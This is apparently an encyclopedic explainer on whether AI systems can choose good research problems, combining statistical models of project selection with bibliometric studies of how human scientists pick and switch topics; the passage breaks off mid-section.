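# Can AI Systems Choose Good Research Problems? Measurement, Forecasts and the Pace of Automated AI Research

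## What is problem selection, and why might it limit automated AI research?

Problem selection is deciding which research question or project to pursue before anyone knows how it will turn out. It differs from execution, which is carrying out a research task that someone has already specified, such as coding, running and analysing an experiment.

AI systems now handle much of the execution in AI research, but people still mostly decide what the systems should work on. This matters for the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better successors, which then do the same. A system that could complete any project, but could not tell a promising one from a poor one, would still need people to direct it. Researchers disagree about how much that would slow progress.

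### Posed problems and chosen problems

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with deep consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

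Nobody had to judge whether the Riemann hypothesis was worth solving. *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* (Howlett, 2026) recounts how David Hilbert put the hypothesis on his list of problems for the twentieth century, and how the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for it in 2000. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement, then ran several proof checkers on the argument.

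The Riemann hypothesis was in this sense a posed problem, because other people had fixed the question and agreed on its value, and everyone could recognise a solution. A researcher who chooses a problem has to find or formulate the question, usually without such agreement. Success on posed problems is therefore strong evidence of an ability to solve problems, but even spectacular success is only weak evidence of an ability to choose them.

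The boundary is not sharp. Alpöge had to decide that a problem almost everyone had left alone was worth attempting, and work on a posed problem can also raise new questions. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, when asked to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, had failed to prove it but had found a related result. Claude then offered to write the result up as a paper. That looks like a small act of selection, since Claude treated a result nobody had requested as worth having, though human mathematicians had already established that the area was interesting.

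### Research taste

Researchers often call good judgement of this kind "taste", but the term also covers all the other judgements that guide open-ended research, including which experiment to run, which result to trust and when to stop. A common division is between strategic taste, the ability to pick the right problem, and tactical taste, the ability to pursue a chosen problem well.

A team that wants AI models to cope better with long tasks uses strategic taste to decide whether to work on the models' memory or their training data. Once the team has chosen memory, it uses tactical taste to decide whether to try an idea on a small model first, what to compare it with, and whether an odd result is a discovery or a bug. The two can overlap, because an odd result that someone decides to investigate may become the next project.

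They differ most in how quickly a researcher can learn them. A researcher often finds out within hours or days that an experiment was badly designed, but may need months or years to find out that a project was badly chosen. Even then, it can be hard to tell whether the idea or the execution was poor. A researcher may therefore get only a few dozen clear lessons in strategic taste over a whole career. Anyone who wants to train an AI system to choose problems, or to test whether it can, faces the same shortage of feedback.

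### Feasibility and interest

The best-known guide to choosing a research problem comes from biology. Alon (2009), in *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, places possible projects on a diagram with two axes. The axes are feasibility, roughly how easily a particular researcher could finish the project with the skills and tools available, and interest, or how much the answer would add to what people know. A researcher can immediately discard any project that is both less feasible and less interesting than another on the diagram. The remaining projects form a curve, known as a Pareto front, along which more interesting projects are always less feasible.

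The best point on that curve depends on the researcher. The head of a laboratory with students to train may want a grand challenge that divides into many smaller projects, while a beginner has reason to prefer something easier. Because no one problem is best for everyone, it is harder to score problem selection on a single scale.

Alon also thinks that scientists choose problems too quickly. New students and postdocs in his laboratory must wait three months before committing to one, because he reasons that a week spent choosing can save months or years later. *How to choose a good scientific problem* says in its abstract that scientists rarely discuss problem choice openly, and that people left to work it out alone may pick whatever will get them published and employed.

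Until recently the Riemann hypothesis was at one extreme of the diagram, with enormous interest and almost no feasibility. In May 2026 the mathematician James Maynard told Howlett that he had no good idea of how to get started on it. Six months later there was a proof. AI had made the problem much more feasible, while its interest had hardly changed. If AI does the same for many problems at once, feasibility will rule out fewer candidates and researchers will have to rely more on their judgement of interest. Their sense of what is feasible will also go out of date faster, so a reasonable decision to decline a problem can become a mistake within months.

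### Where selection enters an AI research project

AI research has its own sequence of stages, and most of them involve choices. For *Automation of AI R&D*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each about their daily work and what machines might take over. The table lists the stages the interviewees described and how hard they expected each to be to automate. The last column marks the stages that involve problem selection or taste.

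| Stage | Typical work | Automation, as Owen's interviewees saw it in 2024 | Choices involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level planning | Research direction, ideas for improving a system | Harder | Which problem to pursue (strategic taste) |
| Detailed planning | Experiment plans, priorities | Unclear | Which experiment to run next (tactical taste) |
| Designing experiments | Writing code, debugging, improving efficiency | Easier for prototypes and debugging, unclear for efficiency | Few; mostly execution |
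| Running experiments | Allocating computing power, watching training runs | Easier for monitoring, unclear for allocation | Which runs deserve scarce computing power |
| Analysing results | Working out what caused an outcome and whether it supports the hypothesis | Harder | Which results to trust and which to follow up |

The order is less strict than a table suggests. Researchers make the large choices at the start of a project but keep making smaller ones as they work. For example, a researcher who is building a new model design may get an unexpected result, form a hypothesis about the cause and devise an experiment to test it, all within the original project.

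Six of the eight interviewees stressed that planning and forming hypotheses were extremely important, but their descriptions suggested that they spent little dedicated time on either and most of their days on engineering and debugging. One called finding a topic "such high leverage" because an unimportant topic drags down the rest of the project. The sample is small, and only three interviewees worked, or had recently worked, at large industrial AI laboratories. But all eight expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on implementation rather than on creating hypotheses or analysing results, and so far they have been right about coding. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code being added to Anthropic's codebase, according to *When AI builds itself*, published by the Anthropic Institute that June.

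Research groups already separate choosing problems from solving them when they train people. Owen noticed that senior advisers contributed roughly the high-level planning and their juniors the detailed planning. At Anthropic, new employees fix a fault that someone else has described, more experienced ones receive a goal and devise the method, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. An organisation that can hand a well-described project to a junior colleague can, in principle, hand it to an AI system, but it cannot so easily hand over the choice of problems.

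Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) divides AI research more finely, into over sixty tasks in six categories. It is named after O\*NET, a database that economists use to break about 1,000 American jobs into tasks, but it covers AI research in far more detail. Epoch's researchers rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement. They split a task in two wherever they thought its parts might become automatable at very different times, and they made the finest divisions in work that calls for taste. For example, the decision whether to scale up a particular recipe for post-training (the refinement of a model after its initial training) can be assessed separately from the coding around it.

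The ratings are subjective, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and a list built from human workflows could miss AI systems that make progress in a very different way. Counting tasks could also overstate progress, because even if AI did 55 of 60 tasks (92%) unaided, the pace of research might still depend on the other five.

### How a small part of the work can set the pace

Computer scientists have a formula for this situation, known as Amdahl's law. Let *f* be the share of the original working time that nobody can speed up, and let *s* be the factor by which everything else gets faster. Then

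total speed-up = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*).

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 10 of which go on choices that only people can make. If AI makes the other 90 days of work ten times faster, the project takes 10 + 9 = 19 days, a speed-up of about 5.3 times. If AI makes that work a hundred times faster, the total falls to 10.9 days, a speed-up of about 9.2 times. Even if that work took no time at all, the 10 days of choosing would remain, so the speed-up cannot exceed tenfold.

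Anthropic has already met one bottleneck of this kind in code review, where AI systems produced code faster than people could check it. On time alone, human problem selection looks like a rather loose constraint. Anthropic estimates that direction-setting takes up only a single-digit percentage of the work, and Owen's interviewees also described it as quick. If it takes 5% of the work, the formula limits the speed-up to twentyfold, and at 2% the limit is fiftyfold. Even with the cautious practice in Alon's laboratory, if three months of choosing came before three years of work, the limit would be thirteenfold, which would still transform AI research.

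But Amdahl's law concerns time and assumes that the work is worth doing. A poor choice of problem takes very little time to make but wastes most of the time that follows. Faster execution reduces the time wasted without making the result more useful. People can also avoid the law's limit on speedup by choosing problems more hastily, but they then choose worse projects. So the share of the working day spent on problem selection is a poor guide to how much it matters.

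### Why scarce computing power raises the stakes

AI research needs computer chips for experiments, often a great many, as well as AI labour. Experiment compute is the computing power available for running experiments, as distinct from the computing power that runs the AI researchers themselves. Faster coding does not create more experiment compute, so a laboratory cannot make up for poor judgement by trying everything.

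Good problem selection matters most when a laboratory has far more ideas than it can test. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month. Its human staff used to propose about 100, so it could run nearly all of them. Now AI systems propose and code 10,000 a month, of which 2% would lead to a useful improvement. If the laboratory chooses 100 at random, it gets about two improvements a month, however quickly the AI systems produce proposals. Choosing well enough to raise the success rate to 6% would triple its output on the same chips. If it could run all 10,000, it would find all 200 useful ideas without any selection.

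Laboratories appear to be moving towards that position. Employees at Anthropic, working with its most capable models, have generated far more ideas and initiatives than the company can pursue. In 2024, three of Owen's interviewees raised compute as a practical obstacle to automation. They suspected that laboratories might prefer to use spare chips for experiments and larger models rather than for AI research agents that needed a lot of computing power.

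Small pilot experiments can partly replace judgement with inexpensive evidence, but only if small-scale results predict large-scale ones, which is not guaranteed. In one project that Anthropic describes, people chose a question in AI safety and wrote the scoring rules, and AI agents designed every experiment. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size the company deploys. Someone still has to judge which small-scale successes justify an expensive trial.

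### A human advantage "for now"

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that people keep a comparative advantage "for now" in research taste and judgement, including choosing which problems matter. It found that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained when the model had to choose goals. Anthropic was assessing its own product, largely from internal data, but it has little obvious reason to invent a weakness in that product. The gap also matches what Owen's interviewees had expected.

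Anthropic doubts that the gap will slow progress much. Its main argument is that AI rarely advances through sudden insight. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and in between researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already good at that kind of work. Even if Claude never acquired good research taste, each person setting directions could steer far more research than before.

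The argument is persuasive about the volume of research but less so about its value. Incremental work also requires problem selection, because a large model fails in many ways at once and somebody must decide which failure is worth a month of experiments. The argument also applies better to tactical taste than to strategic taste. Anthropic's evidence of improvement comes from testing whether models can pick a better next step than a researcher did, in investigations that people had already chosen to begin. Anthropic says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods could produce the ability to choose the investigation in the first place, but anyone forecasting when AI research might become fully automatic still has to put a number on it.

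## How much is better problem selection worth?

Suppose a researcher has ten possible projects and time for only one. With no judgement, they would be choosing at random and would get an average project on average, while with perfect foresight they would always choose the best of the ten. Everyone else falls somewhere in between, and if we can measure how accurate their judgement is, we can use a simple model to estimate roughly where.

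### Picking one project from ten

In a simple model, each of *N* candidate projects has a value *V* that nobody knows in advance. *V* is measured in standard deviations from the average candidate, so a project at +1 beats about 84% of the others. A judge, human or AI, gives every project a rating *S* on the same scale. The correlation between the ratings and the true values is *r*, where 0 means the ratings are pure noise and 1 means they are perfect.

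If values and ratings follow normal distributions, a project with rating *s* has an expected value of *r* × *s*. A judge with *r* = 0.5 who rates a project two standard deviations above average should expect it to turn out one above. The judge picks the highest rating, and statisticians know how high the highest of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution will be on average. Call it *m*(*N*). It is 1.54 for ten candidates, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. So

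expected gain = *r* × *m*(*N*).

Tests of research judgement seldom report *r*. More often they show a judge two projects at a time and report pairwise accuracy, *P*, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the better one. The judge gets a pair right when the difference in ratings points the same way as the difference in values, and for normal variables the probability of that is

*P* = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, which gives *r* = sin(π(*P* − 1/2)).

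An accuracy of 60% therefore corresponds to an *r* of about 0.31, and 77% to about 0.75. Both accuracies come from a benchmark of research judgement. With ten candidates, a judge with perfect foresight would gain 1.54 standard deviations. The 60% judge gains 0.31 × 1.54, or about 0.48, and the 77% judge gains about 1.15. Raising accuracy by 17 percentage points thus multiplies the gain by 2.4.

To express standard deviations as multiples of value, suppose that project value is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. A project one standard deviation above the median is then worth 2.7 times the median project, and a project two above is worth 7.4 times as much. Taking logarithms does not change how projects rank, so the conversion from accuracy still works, with *r* now the correlation between rating and log value. A project with rating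 *s* is expected to be worth exp(*rs* − *r*²/2) times the average candidate. Picking the highest-rated of ten candidates therefore yields, on average, about 1.6 times the value of the average candidate for the 60% judge and 2.65 times for the 77% judge, compared with about 3.4 times with perfect foresight.

The conversion assumes normal distributions and randomly drawn pairs, and a test can easily violate the second assumption. If it pairs a typical project from the top quarter with a typical one from the bottom quarter, the judge with *r* = 0.31 will score about 72% instead of 60%, even though its judgement is no better. Pairing projects close in rank would lower the score.

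The model also assumes that the test measures value, but most tests use a proxy, such as citations or expert ratings. If the proxy correlates with true value at only 0.5, and the judge has no other insight into value, the 77% judge's effective *r* falls from 0.75 to about 0.38 and the gain halves to 0.58.

### A better judge or more candidates?

AI systems can supply candidates far faster than people can, but making up for weak judgement takes a much longer list because *m*(*N*) grows very slowly. With a thousand candidates, the 60% judge gains about 1.00 standard deviation, which is still less than the 77% judge gains with ten. The 60% judge would need roughly 6,000 candidates to catch up.

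The drug industry has long faced this trade-off. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, report that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold through the 1980s and 1990s, and that DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of developing each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

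They modelled drug screening much as above, with a test score that correlates imperfectly with success in patients, and asked how often a candidate that passed the screen would succeed. Over much of the range they studied, increasing the correlation by 0.1 raised that success rate more than screening ten times as many candidates. When the correlation was low, screening more candidates barely helped. They hypothesize that the industry's tests gradually became worse at predicting what works in people.

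Scannell and Bosley's result is stronger than the ten-project model would suggest. In that model, raising *r* by 0.1 adds only 0.15 standard deviations, while going from ten candidates to a hundred adds 0.30 even for the 60% judge. The results differ because the ten-project model measures average value, while Scannell and Bosley count only candidates that clear a very high bar, which a weak judge rarely finds however long the list. A laboratory looking for steady small improvements is closer to the ten-project model, and one that needs a rare breakthrough is closer to Scannell and Bosley's.

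Adding more judges does not reliably substitute for having a good one. In one of Scannell and Bosley's comparisons, a single screen with a correlation of 0.9 with the final outcome needed 14 candidates for each true success, while three successive screens with correlations of 0.6 needed 70. A second screen that agreed closely with the first but poorly with the final outcome could make the selected group worse. A panel of AI reviewers with the same blind spots would have the same problem.

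### When a few projects carry most of the value

The spread of values matters as much as the judge's accuracy. If the standard deviation of log value is 2 instead of 1, the 60% judge's choice is worth about 2.3 times the average candidate, the 77% judge's choice is worth about 5.1 times, and a choice made with perfect foresight is worth 6.7 times. So if research returns are very unequal, good selection is worth much more than in the first example.

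Nobody has cleanly measured the value of research projects, but technology companies have done so for smaller ideas. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, analysed 1,466 experiments at Microsoft's search engine Bing, each of which showed a proposed change to some users and not to others. The experiments averaged about 19 million users each. The main outcome was the share of searches in which people found what they wanted.

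Most changes had almost no effect. The measured effects averaged 0.001%, with a standard deviation of 0.063%, but the largest was 1.525%, about 24 standard deviations above the average. A normal distribution would essentially never produce such a result. After allowing for measurement error, Azevedo and colleagues estimated that the average idea was slightly harmful and that the distribution had extremely fat tails, with very large effects far more common than under a normal curve. A later version of their paper, quoted in *The inequality of A/B testing*, attributes 74.8% of the historical gains to the top 2% of ideas. In the lognormal example with a log standard deviation of 1, the top 2% of projects would account for only about 15% of the total value.

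These were adjustments to a mature product, and Azevedo and colleagues warn against assuming the same distribution elsewhere. Incremental AI research resembles this work, since much of it consists of small changes to an existing system, scored on some metric. More ambitious research resembles it less, though it is hard to see why returns there would be more evenly distributed.

Pairwise accuracy is also a weak measure when the value of projects is fat-tailed. If 2% of projects account for most of the value, only about 4% of random pairs contain one of them, so a judge could get all of those pairs wrong and lose only about four points of accuracy. Two judges who both score 77% could therefore choose projects of very different value, if one can spot the exceptional projects and the other can only sort the ordinary ones.

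### The winner's curse

The top-rated project also tends to be overrated. A project can top a list because it is good or because the judge happened to overestimate it, and usually both have helped. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even when each individual estimate is unbiased. In its simplest case, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is on average worth 0.85 less than estimated.

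The disappointment shrinks as the differences between the true values grow, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation. When the true values differed by one standard deviation of the estimation error, the disappointment was 0.54 instead of the 0.22 originally reported, even though the decision-maker picked the best option 73% of the time.

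The effect is severe for a weak judge choosing among ten projects. If the judge's unbiased estimates correlate with true value at 0.31, the top-rated project will appear to be about 5 standard deviations better than average, but its expected value is only 0.48 standard deviations above average. For the 77% judge, the figures are 2.05 and 1.15. The overestimate grows with the length of the list, because large errors have more chances to reach the top. An AI system that produces thousands of proposals and presents the most promising one will therefore tend to overestimate its value, even if the system has no general bias towards optimism.

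The usual remedy is a Bayesian correction, in which the judge starts from the average value of similar projects and moves only part of the way towards the new estimate. In the normal model, the judge should move a fraction *r*² of the way, which is about 10% for the 60% judge and 56% for the 77% judge. If every estimate is equally noisy, this correction doesn't change the ranking, but it still matters for deciding whether even the best project is worth doing.

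When some estimates are noisier than others, the correction can change which project is chosen. Suppose a project in a familiar area looks 1.5 standard deviations above average, and one in an unfamiliar area looks 3 standard deviations above. If the judge is 77% accurate in the familiar area and 60% accurate in the other, the corrected estimates are about 0.84 and 0.29, so the familiar project is the better choice. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) explain in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* that the right correction also depends on the tails of the distribution. If huge successes do sometimes occur, a spectacular experimental result is more likely to be one of them and should be discounted less than a normal distribution would imply.

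### A poor pool of candidates

Selection can do no better than the best project on the list. Suppose one group's average idea is worth a third of another's. With ten candidates and the lognormal values used earlier, the weaker group, using a judge with 77% accuracy, will choose a project worth about 0.88 times the stronger group's average, which is less than the stronger group would expect from choosing at random.

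A long list of proposals can also offer little choice if they are all variations on one idea. Their values will differ little, and the gain from picking the best one shrinks in proportion to that spread. So a system that rates ideas well may still choose poor problems if neither it nor whoever supplies its proposals thinks of good ones.

*Large Discovery Models* (2026), a proposal for AI systems that search for scientific designs, makes a related distinction between exploration, which tests uncertain candidates already within reach, and discovery, which adds candidates or whole families of designs that the search could not otherwise have reached. The method does not cover research in which nobody can yet specify the objective, the range of options or a way to evaluate them, so it leaves out much of what people mean by choosing a research problem.

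In *AI in Science* (2026), the economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl model scientific productivity as the product of four terms, one each for the stages of generating questions, ideas, designs and tests. Because the terms multiply, doubling the productivity of testing leaves overall productivity unchanged if the productivity of question generation halves. They expect human judgement to remain important in several of these stages for roughly the next ten years, but they assume this rather than derive it from the model.

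### Testing more instead of judging better

The analysis so far assumes that the researcher commits to one project. If trials take few resources, the researcher can instead start several projects, see how they go and keep the best. The table compares the two approaches for ten candidates, on the generous assumption that a trial reveals a project's true value. Gains are in standard deviations. The figures in brackets express them as multiples of an average project's value, assuming values are lognormally distributed.

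| Judge | Try only the top-rated project | Try the five top-rated, keep the best |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 (1.0) | 1.16 (2.5) |
| 60% accurate | 0.48 (1.6) | 1.36 (3.0) |
| 77% accurate | 1.15 (2.65) | about 1.5 (3.4) |
| Perfect foresight | 1.54 (3.4) | 1.54 (3.4) |

Five trials chosen at random do about as well as one project chosen by the 77% judge. With five trials, the 77% judge's advantage over the 60% judge falls from 0.68 standard deviations to about 0.15. Mediocre judgement is therefore only a small disadvantage when trials need few resources and are informative.

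Both conditions matter. If a trial's result correlates with the project's eventual value at only 0.75, five random trials gain 0.87 instead of 1.16. If a fair trial means doing most of the project, the researcher does most of the work of five projects to get one. Small experiments in AI research may take little enough work, but the result in Anthropic's project that did not transfer cleanly to larger models shows that they are not always informative.

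Bing's experiments came close to the ideal because they measured the effect on real users, usually within two weeks. In some areas, engineers screened ideas before these live tests and rejected about 20% of them. A preliminary analysis by Azevedo and colleagues suggested that the screening scores barely predicted the live results. The researchers estimated that testing 20% more ideas, with fewer users per idea, would raise the total gain by about 18%, assuming the extra ideas were as good as the rest.

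In their theory, whether this advice holds depends on how often ideas have very large effects. If effects have thin tails, it is better to screen ideas carefully and run a few large, precise tests. If the tails are fat enough, it is better to test many ideas, because even a small test will reveal the rare big winners that provide most of the gains. Fat tails therefore make good judgement more valuable, but they also strengthen the case for testing when nobody can tell the winners in advance.

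Most researchers can test more than one candidate but not all of them. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, model research as a prioritised search. A person or an AI system estimates each candidate's probability of success and ranks the candidates. The researcher tests them in order and stops at the first success, or when the next candidate's expected payoff no longer covers the cost of a test.

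For example, suppose a success is worth 1, a test costs 0.05, and one in ten candidates succeeds on average. A judge who cannot tell ten candidates apart gives each a 10% chance. The researcher then tests them one at a time until one succeeds, going through all ten if necessary. This finds a success 65% of the time and takes 6.5 tests on average, for an expected profit of 0.33. A better judge recognises that two of the ten have a 40% chance and the other eight only 2.5%. The researcher now tests at most those two. The chance of success is almost the same, at 64%, but the search takes only 1.6 tests on average, and the expected profit rises to 0.56. Better judgement raises the profit here by saving tests. In other cases it makes additional candidates worth testing.

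Being able to try again also changes which project should come first. Suppose one project has a 10% chance of a payoff of 10 and another has a 50% chance of a payoff of 2. Both are worth 1 on average before costs. If each test costs 0.1 and the search stops at the first success, starting with the long shot yields 1.71 on average after costs, while starting with the safer project yields 1.35. The safer project is still available if the long shot fails. The correction for the winner's curse has the opposite effect, since it tends to lower the ranking of uncertain projects. A researcher who can make only one attempt also has less reason to choose the long shot.

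The advantage of better problem selection depends on how long each test takes. When tests take years, a researcher may have to run several at once, and so loses the chance to stop after an early success. Agrawal and colleagues find that it is better to work down the list of projects one by one when tests are fast, but to run a smaller set in parallel when they are slow.

They also argue that prediction and testing capacity are complements, so that more of one makes the other more valuable. This applies to the laboratory imagined earlier, which has far more proposals than it can test and can use every improvement it finds. Better selection gained it four extra improvements a month, and would gain it eight if it could run twice as many experiments. Extra computing power therefore makes good judgement more valuable to the laboratory until it can test a large share of its promising ideas. More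 testing made good judgement less valuable in the table because the researcher there tests half of a short list and keeps only one project.

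## How do human scientists choose problems, and are some reliably better at it?

A judge who is right about 77% of pairs of projects is worth far more than one who is right about 60%. It is hard to observe whether scientists differ this much, because few write down the projects they considered and rejected. Most researchers who study the question therefore use bibliometrics, the statistical analysis of publications. A paper's topic labels and references indicate what its authors decided to study, their earlier papers indicate what they might have studied instead, and later citations serve as a proxy for the value of the choice. But a paper appears only after somebody has chosen a project, carried it out and managed to publish it, and the effects of these three steps are hard to separate afterwards.

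### Reconstructing choices in chemistry

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, built a network of chemicals from about 6.5 million abstracts in MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's database. The library labels each abstract with the chemicals it discusses, and Foster and colleagues linked any two chemicals that appeared in the same abstract. By 2008 the network had 181,078 chemicals and about 85 million links.

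They then compared each year's papers with the network as it stood before that year. A paper could repeat a known link, make a new link between known chemicals, or "jump" to a chemical nobody had studied. Foster and colleagues used an algorithm to find clusters of closely related chemicals, which roughly match scientific subfields. They called a link within one cluster a consolidation and a link between clusters a bridge. There are therefore five strategies: new consolidations, repeated consolidations, new bridges, repeated bridges and jumps.

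| Strategy | Share of links, 1983–2008 | Mean citations per paper in three years | Success rate needed, relative to repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a known link | 85.8% | 8.38 | 1 |
| Make a new link | 12.4% | 11.00 | 0.76 |
| Jump to a new chemical | 1.8% | 12.90 | 0.65 |

The last column shows how often new links and jumps would need to succeed to match the expected citations of repeat projects. A project's expected citations are its chance of producing a paper multiplied by the average citations such a paper receives. If 80% of repeat projects succeed, new links would match them with a success rate of 61%, and jumps with 52%. Foster and colleagues thought the real success rates were probably lower, and concluded that repetition is the best way to maximise expected citations. But their data contained no failed projects, so the conclusion depends on a guess about how often unusual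 projects fail.

Rarer strategies earned more citations. A strategy one-tenth as common as another earned 2.26 more on average, and rarity explained 29% of the variation between yearly averages for the five strategies. Individual papers vary far more, so knowing a paper's strategy would be much less help in predicting its citations.

The mix of strategies barely changed over 25 years, although the number of unexplored links for each known one rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008. Foster and colleagues infer that scientists were neglecting new possibilities, even allowing for the many links that are physically impossible or not worth testing. Winners of 137 scientific prizes jumped and made new consolidations more often than other scientists. They may have been better at judging which risks to take, or they may just have taken more risks, and career incentives affect who can take them.

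### Could scientists have found the same things sooner?

In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) asked whether scientists could have uncovered the same knowledge with less work by choosing different experiments. They again modelled biomedical knowledge as a network, and science as a series of experiments that gradually reveal its links. In millions of articles published over 30 years, they found that scientists mostly explored around central, important molecules. Ball reports in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation* that this preference grew stronger over time.

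Rzhetsky and colleagues measured a strategy's efficiency by counting how many experiments it would need to find a given share of the links that scientists have now found. The usual strategy was far from the best by this measure. It fell furthest short in mature fields, where taking more risks and repeating fewer experiments would have sped up discovery.

Repetition matters more as a field matures. Suppose laboratories choose at random from a list of 10,000 pairs of molecules, without knowing which pairs others have tested. They will need about 6,900 experiments to test half the list, compared with 5,000 if they never repeated a test. To test 90% of it, they will need about 23,000 instead of 9,000. Ball points out that laboratories could avoid much of this repetition by publishing their negative results.

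Rzhetsky and colleagues' calculation benefits from hindsight, and it can include only links that somebody eventually found. It also treats all links as equally valuable, though a scientist who concentrates on important molecules may find fewer but more useful links. There is some evidence that scientists can judge which subjects are important. He and Zhang (2009), in *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge*, examined three decades of discoveries about baker's yeast and found that researchers tended to study important subjects earlier, but also preferred familiar subjects to new ones, which slowed innovation. So scientists' choices can be better than random and still be too conservative.

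### What happens when scientists change topic

The choice to leave a topic is easier to see in publication records than the choice of a particular experiment. Jia, Wang and Szymanski (2017), in *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution*, studied 14,715 physicists who had each published at least 16 papers in the American Physical Society's journals. The journals used codes for 67 main topics. For each physicist, Jia and colleagues made one list of topic weights, *g*₁, from the first eight papers and another, *g*₂, from the last eight. They measured the change of interest as

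*J* = 1 − (*g*₁ · *g*₂) / (|*g*₁| |*g*₂|).

*J* is 0 if the mix of topics stays the same and 1 if the two lists have no topic in common. A physicist who starts with eight papers on superconductivity and ends with four on superconductivity and four on magnetism has a *J* of about 0.29.

Most physicists changed topics little, and the number who made larger changes fell exponentially with the size of the change. Jia and colleagues modelled this as a random walk, in which a scientist wanders along a beach, stepping left or right at random, and publishes a paper whenever there is a shell to pick up. Shells that lie close together represent similar topics. The simulated scientist doesn't know which shells are valuable, yet the model roughly reproduces the distribution of topic changes. That distribution alone therefore doesn't show whether real physicists choose their topics well.

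Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, studied how switching topics relates to success. They linked two papers by the same physicist if the papers shared a reference, and counted each cluster of linked papers as a topic. Most of the 3,420 physicists in their main sample had only a few topics, but recent generations moved back and forth between them more often. The most productive tenth switched less than average during the first 12 years of their careers and more later. The tenth with the most citations per paper switched less at every stage.

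A 2025 *Nature* study of the "pivot penalty" found that the further researchers moved from their past work, the less impact their new work had. It measured this distance by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those its author had cited before. An anonymous referee, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data behind an earlier version but thought the study had not fully explored the benefits of pivoting. The referee also suggested that the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer might explain part of the result.

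Other studies suggest that both the new work and its reception contribute. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that people applying for a PhD outside their previous discipline were already at a disadvantage, before they had much reputation to lose. A recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline removed about three-quarters of this disadvantage, which suggests that connections matter. But the few pivoters who were admitted were less likely to graduate than other students, and no more likely to produce exceptional research. If admissions committees were merely prejudiced against pivoters, those they admitted should have been unusually good.

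Scientists may also pivot because their old work has run into trouble. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) studied American scientists who had collaborated with Chinese colleagues and then changed topics as relations between the countries worsened. Here too, pivoting was associated with fewer citations. These scientists had less choice about changing topics, but they also had trouble getting funding, so the change may not have caused the decline in citations.

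Two studies found the opposite pattern. *Become a better you* (2021) compared scientists' later papers with their own earlier ones and found that those who changed direction most also improved most. This may be because scientists whose early work attracted few citations had more reason to change direction and more room to improve. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) examined papers at two leading machine learning conferences during the rise of deep learning. Researchers who stayed close to their past work received fewer citations than others working on the same topic, in the same year and at the same conference. The popularity of topics explained only about a fifth of the difference.

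Changing topic is therefore not in itself a sign of good or bad judgement. Experience in a field is valuable while the field is stable, but it can quickly lose value when a new method takes over, as deep learning did in AI research. To choose well, a researcher would have to recognise which situation they were in, and the average penalty for changing topic does not show how many researchers can do this.

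### Separating the scientist from the luck

If some scientists are reliably better than others, their papers should consistently do better. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tested this using *c*₁₀, the number of citations a paper receives in its first ten years. They began by looking at timing, and found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. For example, Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn did his prizewinning work after Yale had forced him to retire.

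Most scientists publish their most cited paper within the first 20 years of their careers because that is when they publish the most papers. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citations among each scientist's papers, the typical timing of the most cited paper hardly changed, a pattern they call the random-impact rule.

The rule counts against the idea that scientists learn to choose better problems with experience, because their best papers would then tend to come late. Experience might still improve their judgement while something else, such as their command of new methods, gets worse. But any net improvement is too small to show up in citations.

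Random timing does not mean that all scientists are equal. Sinatra and colleagues first tried a model in which every paper drew its impact from the same distribution, so that scientists differed only in how many papers they published. The model could not explain why papers with very high impact came from scientists whose other papers also did well. They therefore gave each scientist, *i*, a constant personal factor, *Q*, and each paper, *a*, a random potential, *p*:

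*c*₁₀(*i*, *a*) = *Q*(*i*) × *p*(*a*).

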